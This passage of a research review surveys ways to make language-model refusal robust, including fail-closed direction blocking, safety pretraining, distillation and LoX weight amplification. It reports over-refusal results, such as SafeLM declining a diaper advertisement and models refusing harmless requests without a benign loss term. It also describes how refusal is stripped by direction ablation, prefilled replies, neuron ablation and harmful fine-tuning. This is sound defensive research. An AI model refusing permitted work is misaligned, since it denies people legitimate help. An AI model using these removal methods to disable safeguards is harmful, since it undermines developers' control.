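LAT can produce a model that keeps refusing harmful requests without its refusal direction, but it doesn't do so reliably. When Coalson and Hong tested the newer form by removing the difference-in-means direction, attack success ranged from zero in Gemma-2-9B to 56.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

### Ten rounds of blocking and retraining

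Coalson and Hong's training prevents the model from going back to any direction they have already found. Each round has three steps:

1. Search for a direction that causes refusal when added and stops refusal when removed. It can't be a combination of the earlier directions.
2. Add it to the list, and block everything on the list at every layer and token whenever the model reads a harmful request in training.
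3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under these conditions, while keeping its behavior on harmless requests the same.

If $Q_k$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that cover the same space as the first $k$ directions, the blocking operation is

$$B_k(h) = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

This removes every combination of the directions. Suppose the residual stream is $h = (3, 1, 2)$ and the two directions found so far are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Blocking only the newer one leaves $(1.44, -1.08, 2)$, which still has a component of 1.44 along the older one, so the model could go back to using it. Blocking both leaves $(0, 0, 2)$, and the model has to use what remains to refuse.

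The training objective has a term for harmful requests and a term for harmless ones:

$$L_{\text{harm}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, B_k), \qquad L_{\text{benign}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$$L = L_{\text{harm}} + \lambda L_{\text{benign}}$$

In the harm term, $x$ is a harmful request and $y_t$ is token $t$ of a refusal. The term is low when the model gives that refusal a high probability with all the known directions blocked. In the benign term, $x$ is a harmless request, no directions are blocked, and $p_0$ is the original model. KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's predictions have moved from the original's, and is zero if they haven't changed. If the original gave "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, and the trained model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37.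 The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the benign term, and Coalson and Hong used 1.

The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 from XSTest that only sound dangerous. Most example replies came from the original model, so that it could learn a new way of refusing without also having to learn a new style. The selected model came from the training round that was safest on 50 separate harmful prompts.

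### Results on five models and six attacks

Fail-closed alignment had an average attack success rate of 1.6 percent across five models and six jailbreaks, compared with 2.1 to 11.1 percent for the four other defenses. The table compares it with LAT, the closest competitor. "Compliance" is the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Attack success: original / LAT / fail-closed | Compliance: original / LAT / fail-closed |
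|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.2 / 1.3 / 1.0% | 72 / 10 / 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9 / 2.0 / 0.5% | 98 / 60 / 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9 / 3.3 / 1.1% | 98 / 76 / 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5 / 3.2 / 4.6% | 100 / 74 / 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 / 0.6 / 1.1% | 94 / 86 / 96% |

Fail-closed alignment had its clearest advantage against an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The attack never succeeded more than 4.0 percent of the time against fail-closed alignment, but it succeeded at least 17.5 percent of the time against each of the other defenses on at least one model.

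Overall, though, the lead over LAT is small. Fail-closed alignment averaged 1.6 percent and LAT averaged 2.1 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.051). LAT also did better on two of the five models, including Gemma-2-9B. On that model, scrambling the word order still worked against fail-closed alignment 21.5 percent of the time, down from 82 percent in the original model, while LAT and DeepRefusal both reduced that figure to zero. The 21.5 percent result accounts for nearly half of fail-closed alignment's average.

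The case for fail-closed alignment over LAT therefore depends largely on how the models treat harmless requests. Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5 percent of them, compared with 70.5 to 77.8 percent for the other defenses. That figure gives equal weight to ordinary instructions, which nearly every model answers, and the harder XSTest prompts. On the XSTest prompts alone, average compliance fell from 92.4 percent in the original models to 79.6 percent in theirs. Llama-2 7B, which already refused too much, fell from 72 percent to 46 percent. Coalson and Hong also trained their models on other XSTest prompts, which LAT's published recipe doesn't use, so some of the advantage may come from the data.

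The same trade-off between the fail-closed version and DeepRefusal appears with Granite-4.1-8B, a newer IBM model. DeepRefusal had a lower attack success rate, 0.7 percent compared with 1.9 percent, but it answered only 38 percent of the XSTest prompts, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

### Removing all ten directions

When Coalson and Hong cumulatively removed the ten directions from Llama-3-8B, starting with the first, attack success rose from 0 to only 1 percent after all ten were gone. This is the most important test of whether refusal has become redundant, because a single stronger mechanism could also explain low attack success before any directions are removed.

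They compared this with a model trained in the same way except that each round blocked only the newest direction. In that model, attack success climbed steadily to 97 percent as the researchers removed the directions. When they instead added the directions one at a time to harmless requests, five of the ten lowered compliance below 80 percent in each model. So the difference in robustness came from blocking the earlier directions during training, not from having several directions that could cause refusal, which both models had.

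The result is strong evidence that none of the ten directions is a single point of failure. But by the end of the tenth round, a model has already been trained to refuse with exactly these directions removed, so the test shows only that it can still do so on new requests. Removing a direction that was never removed in training is a harder test. When Coalson and Hong searched the finished Llama-3-8B for a new direction and removed only that one, attack success was 17.0 percent, far below the original model's 93.0 percent but well above the 1 percent with all ten old directions removed. In the other three models they tested this way, attack success was at most 1.5 percent.

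The other limit is that the model still refuses after all ten directions are removed, so something else must also cause refusal, and nobody has identified it. Coalson and Hong also didn't test whether any one direction could maintain refusal with everything else disabled. Their closest test added directions to harmless requests, and it showed that some directions can produce refusal by themselves.

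### Directions that barely activate

The ten directions also differ in how active they are in ordinary use. In Llama-3-8B, the first five were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones. The last five had a cosine similarity of about zero with the model's activations on every kind of prompt. A few of the last five may still respond very slightly to harmful requests, since eight of the ten directions showed a statistically detectable difference between harmful and harmless requests, but they are too weak to have much effect.

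Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds train the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures, such as nonlinear combinations of activations. That would also explain why the model still refuses without the ten directions. Alternatively, the later rounds may have had little left to improve. In Gemma-2-2B, the average success rate of four strong attacks fell from 54.8 percent to 1.2 percent by the seventh round, and most of that drop came in the first five rounds.

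The five active directions aren't fully independent either. The jailbreaks weakened all of them, by between 10 and 58 percent. Two of the attacks cut the first two directions by more than half and the next three by 25 to 45 percent. If the directions were independent, an attack on one shouldn't affect the rest. They probably share an earlier step that detects harm, as the signals in Phi-4-mini seemed to.

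An attack that only partly suppresses the alarms can still leave enough signal to trigger a refusal. In the toy example with two alarms of +5 and a constant of -2, halving both alarms lowers a harmful request's total from 8 to 3, and the model refuses. With only one alarm, halving it leaves a total of 0.5, and the model barely refuses. The second alarm adds margin even though the attack weakens both.

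### A redundant exception

Fail-closed alignment doesn't make caution the default. The benign term in the training objective rewards the model for responding to harmless requests as it did before, with nothing blocked. Any new refusal mechanism therefore has to stay inactive unless the request looks harmful.

With $\lambda$ set to zero, so that only refusals counted, Gemma-2-2B answered just 40.8 percent of harmless requests. With $\lambda$ set to 2, it answered 94.5 percent, and average attack success rose only from 0.1 to 1.8 percent. Without the benign term, training the model to refuse under blocking also makes it refuse many harmless requests, which is closer to a cautious default but makes the model much less useful.

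The remaining failures are also consistent with safe behavior being a gated exception. In one of Coalson and Hong's examples, Gemma-2-9B answered a harmful request that a jailbreak presented as a training exercise for disaster response. They attribute this to the model not recognizing the harm. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default would refuse such a request, but it would also refuse requests for real training exercises.

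"Fail-closed" therefore describes what happens when part of the refusal mechanism breaks after the model has detected harm. If the model doesn't detect the harm, it still fails open.

### Attacks outside the training

Redundancy on the prompt also didn't protect Llama-3-8B, the model with the best results against jailbreaks, once a reply had begun. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the fail-closed version continued harmfully 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time. The other models did better, and the average rate of harmful continuations across all five fell from 49.6 to 21.7 percent.

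DeepRefusal suggests that training a model on replies that start harmfully could be a remedy. When Xie and colleagues left out this training, the same kind of attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when they included it. Blocking directions and teaching a model to stop partway through a reply seem to solve different problems, and developers could combine them.

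Fail-closed training made the models' neurons harder to attack. In three of the four original models that Coalson and Hong tested, ablating neurons associated with safety raised attack success to at least 85 percent while lowering general accuracy by less than 8 percent. In the trained models, reaching that rate lowered accuracy by about 19 percent. The researchers judged success by how replies began, so some of these apparent successes may have been garbled text. The result still suggests that safety overlaps more with general ability in the trained models. That overlap makes safety harder to remove, but it would also make safety harder for a developer to correct without side effects.

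Coalson and Hong steered the trained models only toward refusal. No experiment in their paper or its appendices pushes a model away from refusal, so they did not test whether extra alarms help against such a push, as the alarms did in the toy example.

A more serious gap concerns attackers who repeat the search. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested defenses against an attack that estimates a new direction after each removal. On Llama-3-8B, even the best of the trained defenses, which included LAT and ReFAT, had a worst-case attack success rate of 58 percent. The study didn't include fail-closed alignment, which might do better because its training resembles this attack, but further rounds could raise the 17.0 percent from one fresh direction.

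Coalson and Hong also didn't test fine-tuning attacks, and Xie and colleagues explicitly excluded them. Further training could weaken all the redundant safeguards at once, so we can't predict from the ten-direction test how long the redundancy would last.

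## Building safety in during pretraining

Fail-closed training and the other methods described so far mostly start with a model that already tends to go along with its prompt, so they have to overcome that tendency to make the model cautious. If pretraining included cautious text throughout, the tendency might never form, and caution could become the default.

Some refusal appears in pretraining without anyone planning it. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that three base models refused 15 to 48 percent of harmful requests. In each model, ablating a circuit with less than 1 percent of the parameters brought refusals to zero. A behavior can therefore come from pretraining and still be localized. When run alone, each circuit refused every harmful request in one test, more than the full model did, so the rest of the network may normally suppress refusals.

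### The ingredients of Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to build caution into models during pretraining. They pretrained a family of 1.7-billion-parameter models, which they call SafeLM, on 600 billion tokens of text.

The first component is filtering. Two classifiers score each web document for harm from 0 to 5, and the higher score is used because the researchers cared more about catching harmful text than about avoiding false alarms. This scoring is error-prone. One model they tried gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

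Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite the documents that scored 1 to 3, instead of discarding everything harmful. The new versions keep the facts and explain why the subject is sensitive. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

The researchers turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or with roles such as student and teacher, which might make refusal less dependent on the Assistant character. They then turned the dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic text about AI during pretraining can also shape the Assistant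 character directly.

The last component is a harm tag, a special token that the researchers scattered through unsafe passages so that the model would learn to predict it near harmful text. The SafeBeam method uses these predictions when the model generates text. It keeps several possible continuations, discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the tag, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

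### What each ingredient added

Before post-training, an ordinary base model produced harmful continuations of harmful prompts 44 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the safety-pretrained one. Post-training that included refusal examples then brought the rate close to zero for every version. The differences returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless grade-school math problems.

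| Pretraining data | Attack success after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Removing bad examples therefore doesn't by itself make a model cautious. This is also evidence against a guess in *base llms refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the base version of Gemma 2 refuses because Google filtered its pretraining data.

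The tags behind the drop from 20 to about 8 percent were designed for use with SafeBeam, which checks the model's text for harm as it is written. This is closer to attaching a monitor than to changing the model's disposition, and anyone who has the weights can generate text without it. Still, the tags worked much better when the model learned them in pretraining. A model that first saw them in post-training had an attack success rate of about 30 percent after the math fine-tuning.

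The recipe had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on nine tests was 42.9 percent with rewriting, refusals and moral education, and 42.8 percent with unfiltered data. Maini and colleagues also found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. However, in *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) rated 88.7 percent of SafeLM's replies to ordinary requests as helpful, compared with 93.7 percent for their own standard model. For instance, SafeLM refused to write a diaper advertisement because it involved children's products.

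### Removing a direction from the checkpoints

Safety that comes from many kinds of text might also be spread more widely through the network. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* tested this on six Safety Pretraining checkpoints and four ordinary chat models (SmolLM2, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GLM-4-9B). The researchers removed one direction from a copy of each model, then compared the originals and copies by giving each of the 20 systems 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

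The checkpoint trained with the full recipe lost the fewest refusals when the direction was removed. Those trained on rewritten text plus either tags or refusal dialogues also lost fairly few. The checkpoint trained on rewritten text without tags or refusal dialogues refused harmful requests most often at first, but lost many of its refusals after the removal. The unfiltered and filtered-only checkpoints lost refusals too. The paper infers that the combined recipe spreads safety across the model's representations, and that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. However, it did not test refusals alone, because every checkpoint trained on refusal dialogues was also trained on rewritten text.

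The ranking is also less certain than it looks. With 50 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the paper gives no error bars. All the checkpoints have 1.7 billion parameters. Those with tags were also trained on tagged examples in post-training, so pretraining wasn't the only difference between them and the others. The judge sorted replies into refusals and non-refusals without checking whether they were coherent. One of the paper's authors, Sachin Goyal, also worked on Safety Pretraining.

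A more basic problem is how the researchers chose the direction. According to the paper, they subtracted each group's average from that group's activations, then took the direction along which the results varied most. That subtraction removes the difference in means between the two groups. Suppose the activations are (4, 0) and (4, 2) on two harmful requests and (1, 0) and (1, 2) on two harmless ones. The difference in means is (3, 0). After the subtraction, every activation is (0, -1) or (0, 1), so the direction of greatest variation is (0, 1), which doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

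If the experiment followed this description, some models may have kept refusing because the edit missed their refusal direction. That might explain why Qwen3 lost no refusals even though it wasn't trained with this recipe, a result the paper doesn't explain. The edit did reduce refusals in several models, most of all in Llama-3.3, so the direction it removed was sometimes relevant. But the experiment is only weak evidence that safety pretraining distributes refusal widely until someone repeats it with a difference in means.

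### When to introduce the safety data

If learning caution first makes it the default, starting earlier should make it more durable. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They added the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, after 60 percent, or not at all. Until then, each model saw only the safest documents.

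With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest, and the one trained only on safe documents was the least safe. After fine-tuning on math, starting at 20 percent gave the strongest protection. Starting from the beginning was best only with SafeBeam, perhaps because it gave the model the most training in predicting the tag.

The activations showed a different pattern. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's last-layer activations to tell safe text from unsafe text. The classifiers worked best for the models with the earliest start, especially with tags. So the model that best separates safe from unsafe text internally may not be the one that best resists fine-tuning. The same mismatch appeared with unanswerable questions.

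Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data may work better once a model has learned basic language and facts, but they didn't test this. Starting later also meant using less safety data in total. They reply that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer. That rules out a simple rule that more is better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of timing. Varying the start time while keeping the amount fixed would show whether timing matters. The error bars for ordinary sampling came from repeated sampling, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers pretrained the models again.

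### Safe text can still teach unsafe answers

Li and colleagues tested whether a model could learn harmful behavior from entirely safe text. They invented compounds and their effects, then trained models with 135 million parameters on those facts. They classed statements of what a compound does as safe, even if the effect was bad, since a patient might ask about side effects. Answers that named a compound to produce a given harmful effect counted as unsafe.

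Models pretrained on data with every unsafe statement filtered out still answered 43.2 percent of harmful questions after post-training and then fine-tuning on harmless data. They had apparently learned to reverse facts, so they could use a statement about a drug's side effect to answer a question about how to cause it. When the researchers rewrote the unsafe statements as warnings instead, the rate was higher, at 62.0 percent, although these warnings followed a template and were much simpler than Maini and colleagues' rewritten documents. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

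### Safety reflection

Li and colleagues instead teach a model to judge text as it goes along. In *safety reflection pretraining*, they split each document into segments of up to 100 words, and a small classifier adds a verdict of safe or unsafe after each one. An unsafe verdict also includes a category and ends the document, so the model learns to stop there. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in this format and included similar verdicts in its post-training data.

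The researchers then compared models that had learned to reflect at different stages of training. The table shows how often each model continued harmfully when given the opening of a harmful answer.

| Stage with reflections | Harmful continuations |
|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Reflection in pretraining gave no protection here when post-training left it out. It had made the base model safer, lowering harmful continuations on a separate test from 9.9 to 2.9 percent, but ordinary post-training was enough to stop the model from using what it had learned. This is strong evidence that learning a safe behavior during pretraining doesn't make it a lasting default.

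Training the model to reflect during pretraining strengthened the habit it learned in post-training. The model trained to reflect in both stages recognized 91 percent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 percent for the model trained to reflect only in post-training, and it skipped reflection less often under attack. Training in both stages also produced the lowest attack success rates at every model size the researchers tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

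The fine-tuning results depend heavily on who controls the model. The researchers mixed about 30 of each model's own post-training examples into the attacker's data. For the reflection model, they also began each reply with the marker that opens a reflection. With both protections, its attack success rate was zero after fine-tuning on math and 7.0 percent after fine-tuning on harmful answers. SafeLM had the added examples but no reflections, and its rate after the harmful fine-tuning exceeded 75 percent, or 60 percent with SafeBeam.

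Without the two protections, the reflection model's rates rose to 20.75 and 79.5 percent. A company that runs fine-tuning on its own servers could keep both in place, but someone who downloads the weights could omit them.

The failures also show that the model answers by default. In the researchers' example, after harmful fine-tuning without the protections, it wrote no verdict and answered the request. An unsafe verdict stops it, so reflection is a gated exception even though the model practiced it throughout pretraining. Frequent verdicts give the exception more chances to work. In a smaller model, harmful continuations rose from 21 to 33 percent when the maximum segment grew from 100 to 1,000 words, though the rise wasn't steady.

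### Distilling safety into ordinary models

Repeating safety pretraining for every new model would be expensive. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to pass SafeLM's safety to other models by *distillation*, which trains a student model to match a teacher's predictions. The student writes a reply to a prompt from the Safety Pretraining data, and training minimizes

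$$\sum_l \text{KL}(p_l \,\|\, q_l)$$

where $p_l$ is the student's distribution over the next token at position $l$, and $q_l$ is SafeLM's distribution at the same point. KL is the divergence that Coalson and Hong used to keep behavior on harmless requests unchanged. Here it corrects the student on text that the student itself produced, including harmful text that SafeLM would be unlikely to write. A second part of the training uses ordinary instructions to preserve the student's abilities. For students that divide text into different tokens, the researchers used a related method that first aligns the two sets of tokens.

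They compared the students with models that had only ordinary safety training, before and after fine-tuning on math. Attack success and general ability are each averages over four tests.

| Model | Attack success | General ability before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after ordinary safety training | 0.2% → 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, ordinary safety training | 2.6% → 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, distilled on its own replies | 0.2% → 5.2% | 48.2% |
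| SmolLM2 1.7B, distilled on SafeLM's replies | 0.3% → 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary safety training | 0.6% → 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, distilled on its own replies | 1.7% → 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary safety training | 0.5% → 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, distilled on its own replies | 0.4% → 11.9% | 54.5% |

The two distilled versions of SmolLM2 were almost equally safe before fine-tuning, but only the one that learned from its own replies stayed fairly safe afterward, so testing them beforehand wouldn't have shown which would last. The teacher also mattered, because the student's rate rose from 1.8 to 15.8 percent when the teacher had only ordinary safety training. The method also worked on a model that handles images, limiting the rise after fine-tuning to 8.8 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for ordinary safety training.

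These students had ordinary pretraining and became more durable afterward, so a model can keep some safety through fine-tuning without having learned it during its own pretraining. But they were less durable than SafeLM. When harmful examples made up 10 percent of the fine-tuning data, attack success was 51.0 percent for the distilled SmolLM2 and 57.4 percent for the version with ordinary safety training. With 20 percent or more harmful data, the distilled model had no advantage over that version. SafeLM's attack success rate was 23.2 percent with 20 percent harmful data and 40.8 percent with 40 percent.

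SafeLM's low general ability seems to come from something about the pretraining runs other than safety pretraining, which Shang and colleagues blame for it. Maini and colleagues' model trained on unfiltered data scored 27.4 percent on the MMLU knowledge test. In Shang and colleagues' tests, SafeLM scored 26.6 percent and SmolLM2 scored 49.6 percent. Because SafeLM and SmolLM2 seem to differ in more than safety data, Maini and colleagues' own comparison is a cleaner test of durability.

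### Durable, distributed or a default?

Safety pretraining has made refusal more durable under harmless fine-tuning, at least in models with 1.7 billion parameters. It gives less protection against fine-tuning on harmful data, and SafeLM failed when nearly all the data was harmful. The evidence that it distributes refusal widely comes from one small experiment with a doubtful choice of direction. No experiment shows that it makes caution the default, and the reflection model's failures suggest that it doesn't.

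Durability alone doesn't show that a model has either of the other properties. In the toy example, suppose pretraining strengthens the single alarm from +5 to +9 and leaves the constant at -2. A harmful request now totals +7. Fine-tuning that weakens the alarm by 4 leaves a total of +3, so the model still refuses. But refusal still depends on one alarm, and the model still answers by default.

Measurements inside the models could distinguish these possibilities. To test whether refusal is widely distributed, researchers could remove the difference-in-means refusal direction, estimate a new one, and repeat until the model stops refusing. They could remove random directions as a comparison. If the model still refused after several removals, keeping only one of the refusal directions would show whether one is enough to produce refusal or whether refusal depends on many together.

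To test whether a model is cautious by default, researchers need requests that produce only a weak harm signal, such as Frank's ciphered requests, which Phi-4-mini never refused. A model that is cautious by default should refuse many such requests, including harmless ones, unless something else signals that they are safe. Researchers would have to check that the harm signal was weak, since a model could also refuse because it had detected the harm despite the disguise.

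To learn why refusal survives fine-tuning, researchers could track the internal refusal score on harmful and harmless requests as the weights change. If the score fell equally on both, that would suggest that training had lowered the constant. If it fell only on harmful requests, that would suggest that training had weakened the alarm or disconnected it from refusal. The Safety Pretraining checkpoints would suit all these tests because they share an architecture and a token budget and include a control trained on unfiltered data.

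## Strengthening a compact safety component against fine-tuning

Safety pretraining made refusal last longer under harmless fine-tuning, but it requires training a model from scratch. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improved durability with arithmetic on the weights of a finished model. Its method, low-rank extrapolation, finds a small part of the weights that carries much of the model's safety and amplifies it. This is the strongest argument for localizing safety, because the method uses the concentration of safety that other defenses try to remove.

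### The few directions that carry safety

Suppose a developer has kept a model's weights from before and after safety training. For each weight matrix, subtracting the first version from the second gives the change that safety training made. *Singular value decomposition* writes this change as a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta W_{\text{align}} = W_{\text{align}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

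Each term measures how far the matrix's input extends along one direction, $v_i$, and produces an output along another, $u_i$, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and keeping only the first $k$ gives a *low-rank* version of the change.

Perin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-2 7B on 65,600 examples of preferred and rejected replies. They then returned to the base weights and added back only the strongest terms of the weight change. Six terms per matrix were enough to bring attack success to zero, and three were enough in three other models. In Llama-2 7B, the ten strongest terms made up only about 39 percent of the change's overall size. Most of the change was spread over many weaker terms that the model didn't need in order to refuse the attack requests.

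The component is therefore localized if one counts terms within a matrix, but it extends through the whole network because the researchers kept these terms in every matrix.

### Measuring how much survives

Let $U_k$ be the matrix whose columns are the first $k$ output directions. Then $P_k(M) = U_k U_k^\top M$ is the part of a matrix $M$ that produces output along those directions. Perin and colleagues compare this part's share before and after fine-tuning:

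$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{\|P_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}})\|}{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}}\|}, \qquad R_{\text{ft}} = \frac{\|P_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}})\|}{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}\|}$$

Here $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ is the change fine-tuning made, and the size $\|M\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The ratio $R_{\text{ft}}/R_{\text{align}}$ is their estimate of how much safety is left.

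For example, suppose that safety training changed a matrix by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that $k$ is 1. The strongest term has size 4 and the whole change has size 5, so $R_{\text{align}}$ is 0.8. If fine-tuning lowers the 4 to 3 and raises the 3 to 4, $R_{\text{ft}}$ is 3/5, or 0.6, and the ratio is 0.75.

The researchers trained four versions of Llama-2 7B on different amounts of safety data, then fine-tuned each on grade-school math. The ratios below use the ten strongest terms.

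| Safety examples | Ratio after fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.39 | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0.45 | 32% |
| 45,000 | 0.46 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.56 | 15% |

Models with higher ratios mostly stayed safer, but they had also had more safety training, which could explain both the higher ratios and the greater safety. A low ratio may mean that fine-tuning wore the safety component down, as Perin and colleagues propose, or only that it added a lot of other material. For example, if fine-tuning left the 4 unchanged and raised the 3 to 8, the ratio would fall to 0.56 even though the safety component was intact.

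### Amplifying the component

LoX adds an extra copy of the strongest terms, scaled by $\alpha$:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha\, P_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}})$$

In the example, setting $\alpha$ to 1 doubles the 4 to 8. The same fine-tuning then leaves 7 and 4, so $R_{\text{ft}}$ is 0.87 instead of 0.6. In the main experiment, $k$ was 6 and $\alpha$ was 1.25, which made the six strongest terms 2.25 times their original size.

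Perin and colleagues compared LoX with SafeInst, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests after each kind of fine-tuning. The rate was zero before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | No defense | LoX | SafeInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems (harmless) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca, general instructions (harmless) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
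| Dolly, general instructions (harmless) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Examples of an obedient character (malicious) | 84% | 42% | 14% |
| Harmful answers (malicious) | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX did worse than SafeInst on three of the five datasets, by a wide margin on the obedient character dataset. It did far better on the harmful answers dataset, although SafeInst had only three safety examples in that test. More importantly, a developer can apply LoX before releasing the weights, whereas SafeInst depends on whoever does the fine-tuning.

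After fine-tuning, accuracy on the math problems was slightly lower with LoX (36.5 percent) than without it (37.1 percent). Before fine-tuning, though, LoX lowered the model's average helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model answered some harmful requests with just "No". More amplification produced gibberish, which the researchers' scoring would count as safe. Such damage doesn't explain the result on Dolly, where the fine-tuned model was slightly more helpful with LoX than without it. Perin and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

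The benefit also varied between models and runs. In the Llama model with the least safety training, LoX raised attack success after fine-tuning on the obedient character from 69 to 81 percent. In the main model, the 42 percent for that dataset is the average of three runs, at 12, 38 and 77 percent. LoX made two Mistral models much more resistant to fine-tuning on the obedient character, but it lowered their attack success after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only three points, to 77 and 66 percent.

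A larger component does not always make the model safer, either. When $\alpha$ was only 0.5, amplifying six terms made the main model more vulnerable to the obedient character than no amplification did, at 98 percent. Amplifying 100 terms lowered this to 77 percent, and amplifying all of them lowered it to 51 percent. The weaker terms therefore seem to add some resistance, but amplifying all the terms made the model break down sooner as $\alpha$ rose.

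Perin and colleagues explain the benefit by mapping attack success across nearby weight values. The original model was in a narrow safe region, where a small change could make it unsafe. LoX moved it to a wider one, so the same fine-tuning no longer pushed it out of the safe region.

### Size and spread

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* favors spreading safety signals broadly because this may make them harder to erase. LoX complicates this view because a signal's size can matter more than its spread for resisting fine-tuning.

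In the toy example, suppose fine-tuning weakens every alarm by 60 percent. A single alarm of +5 falls to +2, so a harmful request's total drops to zero and the model complies. Spreading the alarm across ten parts of +0.5 doesn't help here, because fine-tuning can weaken all of them at once. Each falls to +0.2, and the total is again zero. Making the single alarm 2.25 times as large raises it to +11.25. The same fine-tuning then reduces it to +4.5, which leaves a total of +2.5, so the model still refuses.

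A second method enlarges something even more compact. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthened the refusal direction itself by changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, \hat{s}\, \bar{w}^\top$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the matrix's rows. For a typical input, the added term pushes the output toward refusal. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, Llama-2 7B refused 82.7 percent of harmful requests without this change and 98.6 percent with it. Making the change after fine-tuning instead raised refusals only to 85.5 percent. That comparison covers one model and one dataset.

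The method also made jailbreaks succeed less often in nearly every test across nine models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate on one set of disguised requests fell from 90.7 to 36.7 percent. The models usually answered only slightly fewer harmless requests, but the smallest model's rate fell from 98.6 to 91.4 percent. *LSSF (2026)*, which also adds low-rank safety components to a model's weights, found that these components preserved refusal more consistently across kinds of fine-tuning than competing methods.

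However, these components may not be specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) examined the strongest directions of safety-related weight changes in five Llama and Qwen models. The researchers fine-tuned the models on math or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This part preserved more of the math gain and more of the harm than the part along random directions did. When they removed it from an update trained on both kinds of data, math ability and harmfulness fell together.

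The finding doesn't contradict LoX, which amplifies the changes safety training made along these directions, regardless of what else uses them. But it suggests that LoX strengthens a broadly influential part of the network rather than a separate safety module, which may be why the amplified model became less helpful.

### Easier to find and remove?

Abu Shairah and colleagues' method strengthens the refusal direction, which doesn't help if an attacker can remove that direction. Everything the method adds to a matrix's output lies along it, so removing exactly that direction would delete the whole addition. The result would be identical to the original model with its refusal direction removed.

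Whether a larger component is also easier to find is less clear. Brugere and colleagues measure how well a direction separates harmful from harmless requests with

$$d = \frac{(\mu_H - \mu_B)^2}{s_H^2 + s_B^2}$$

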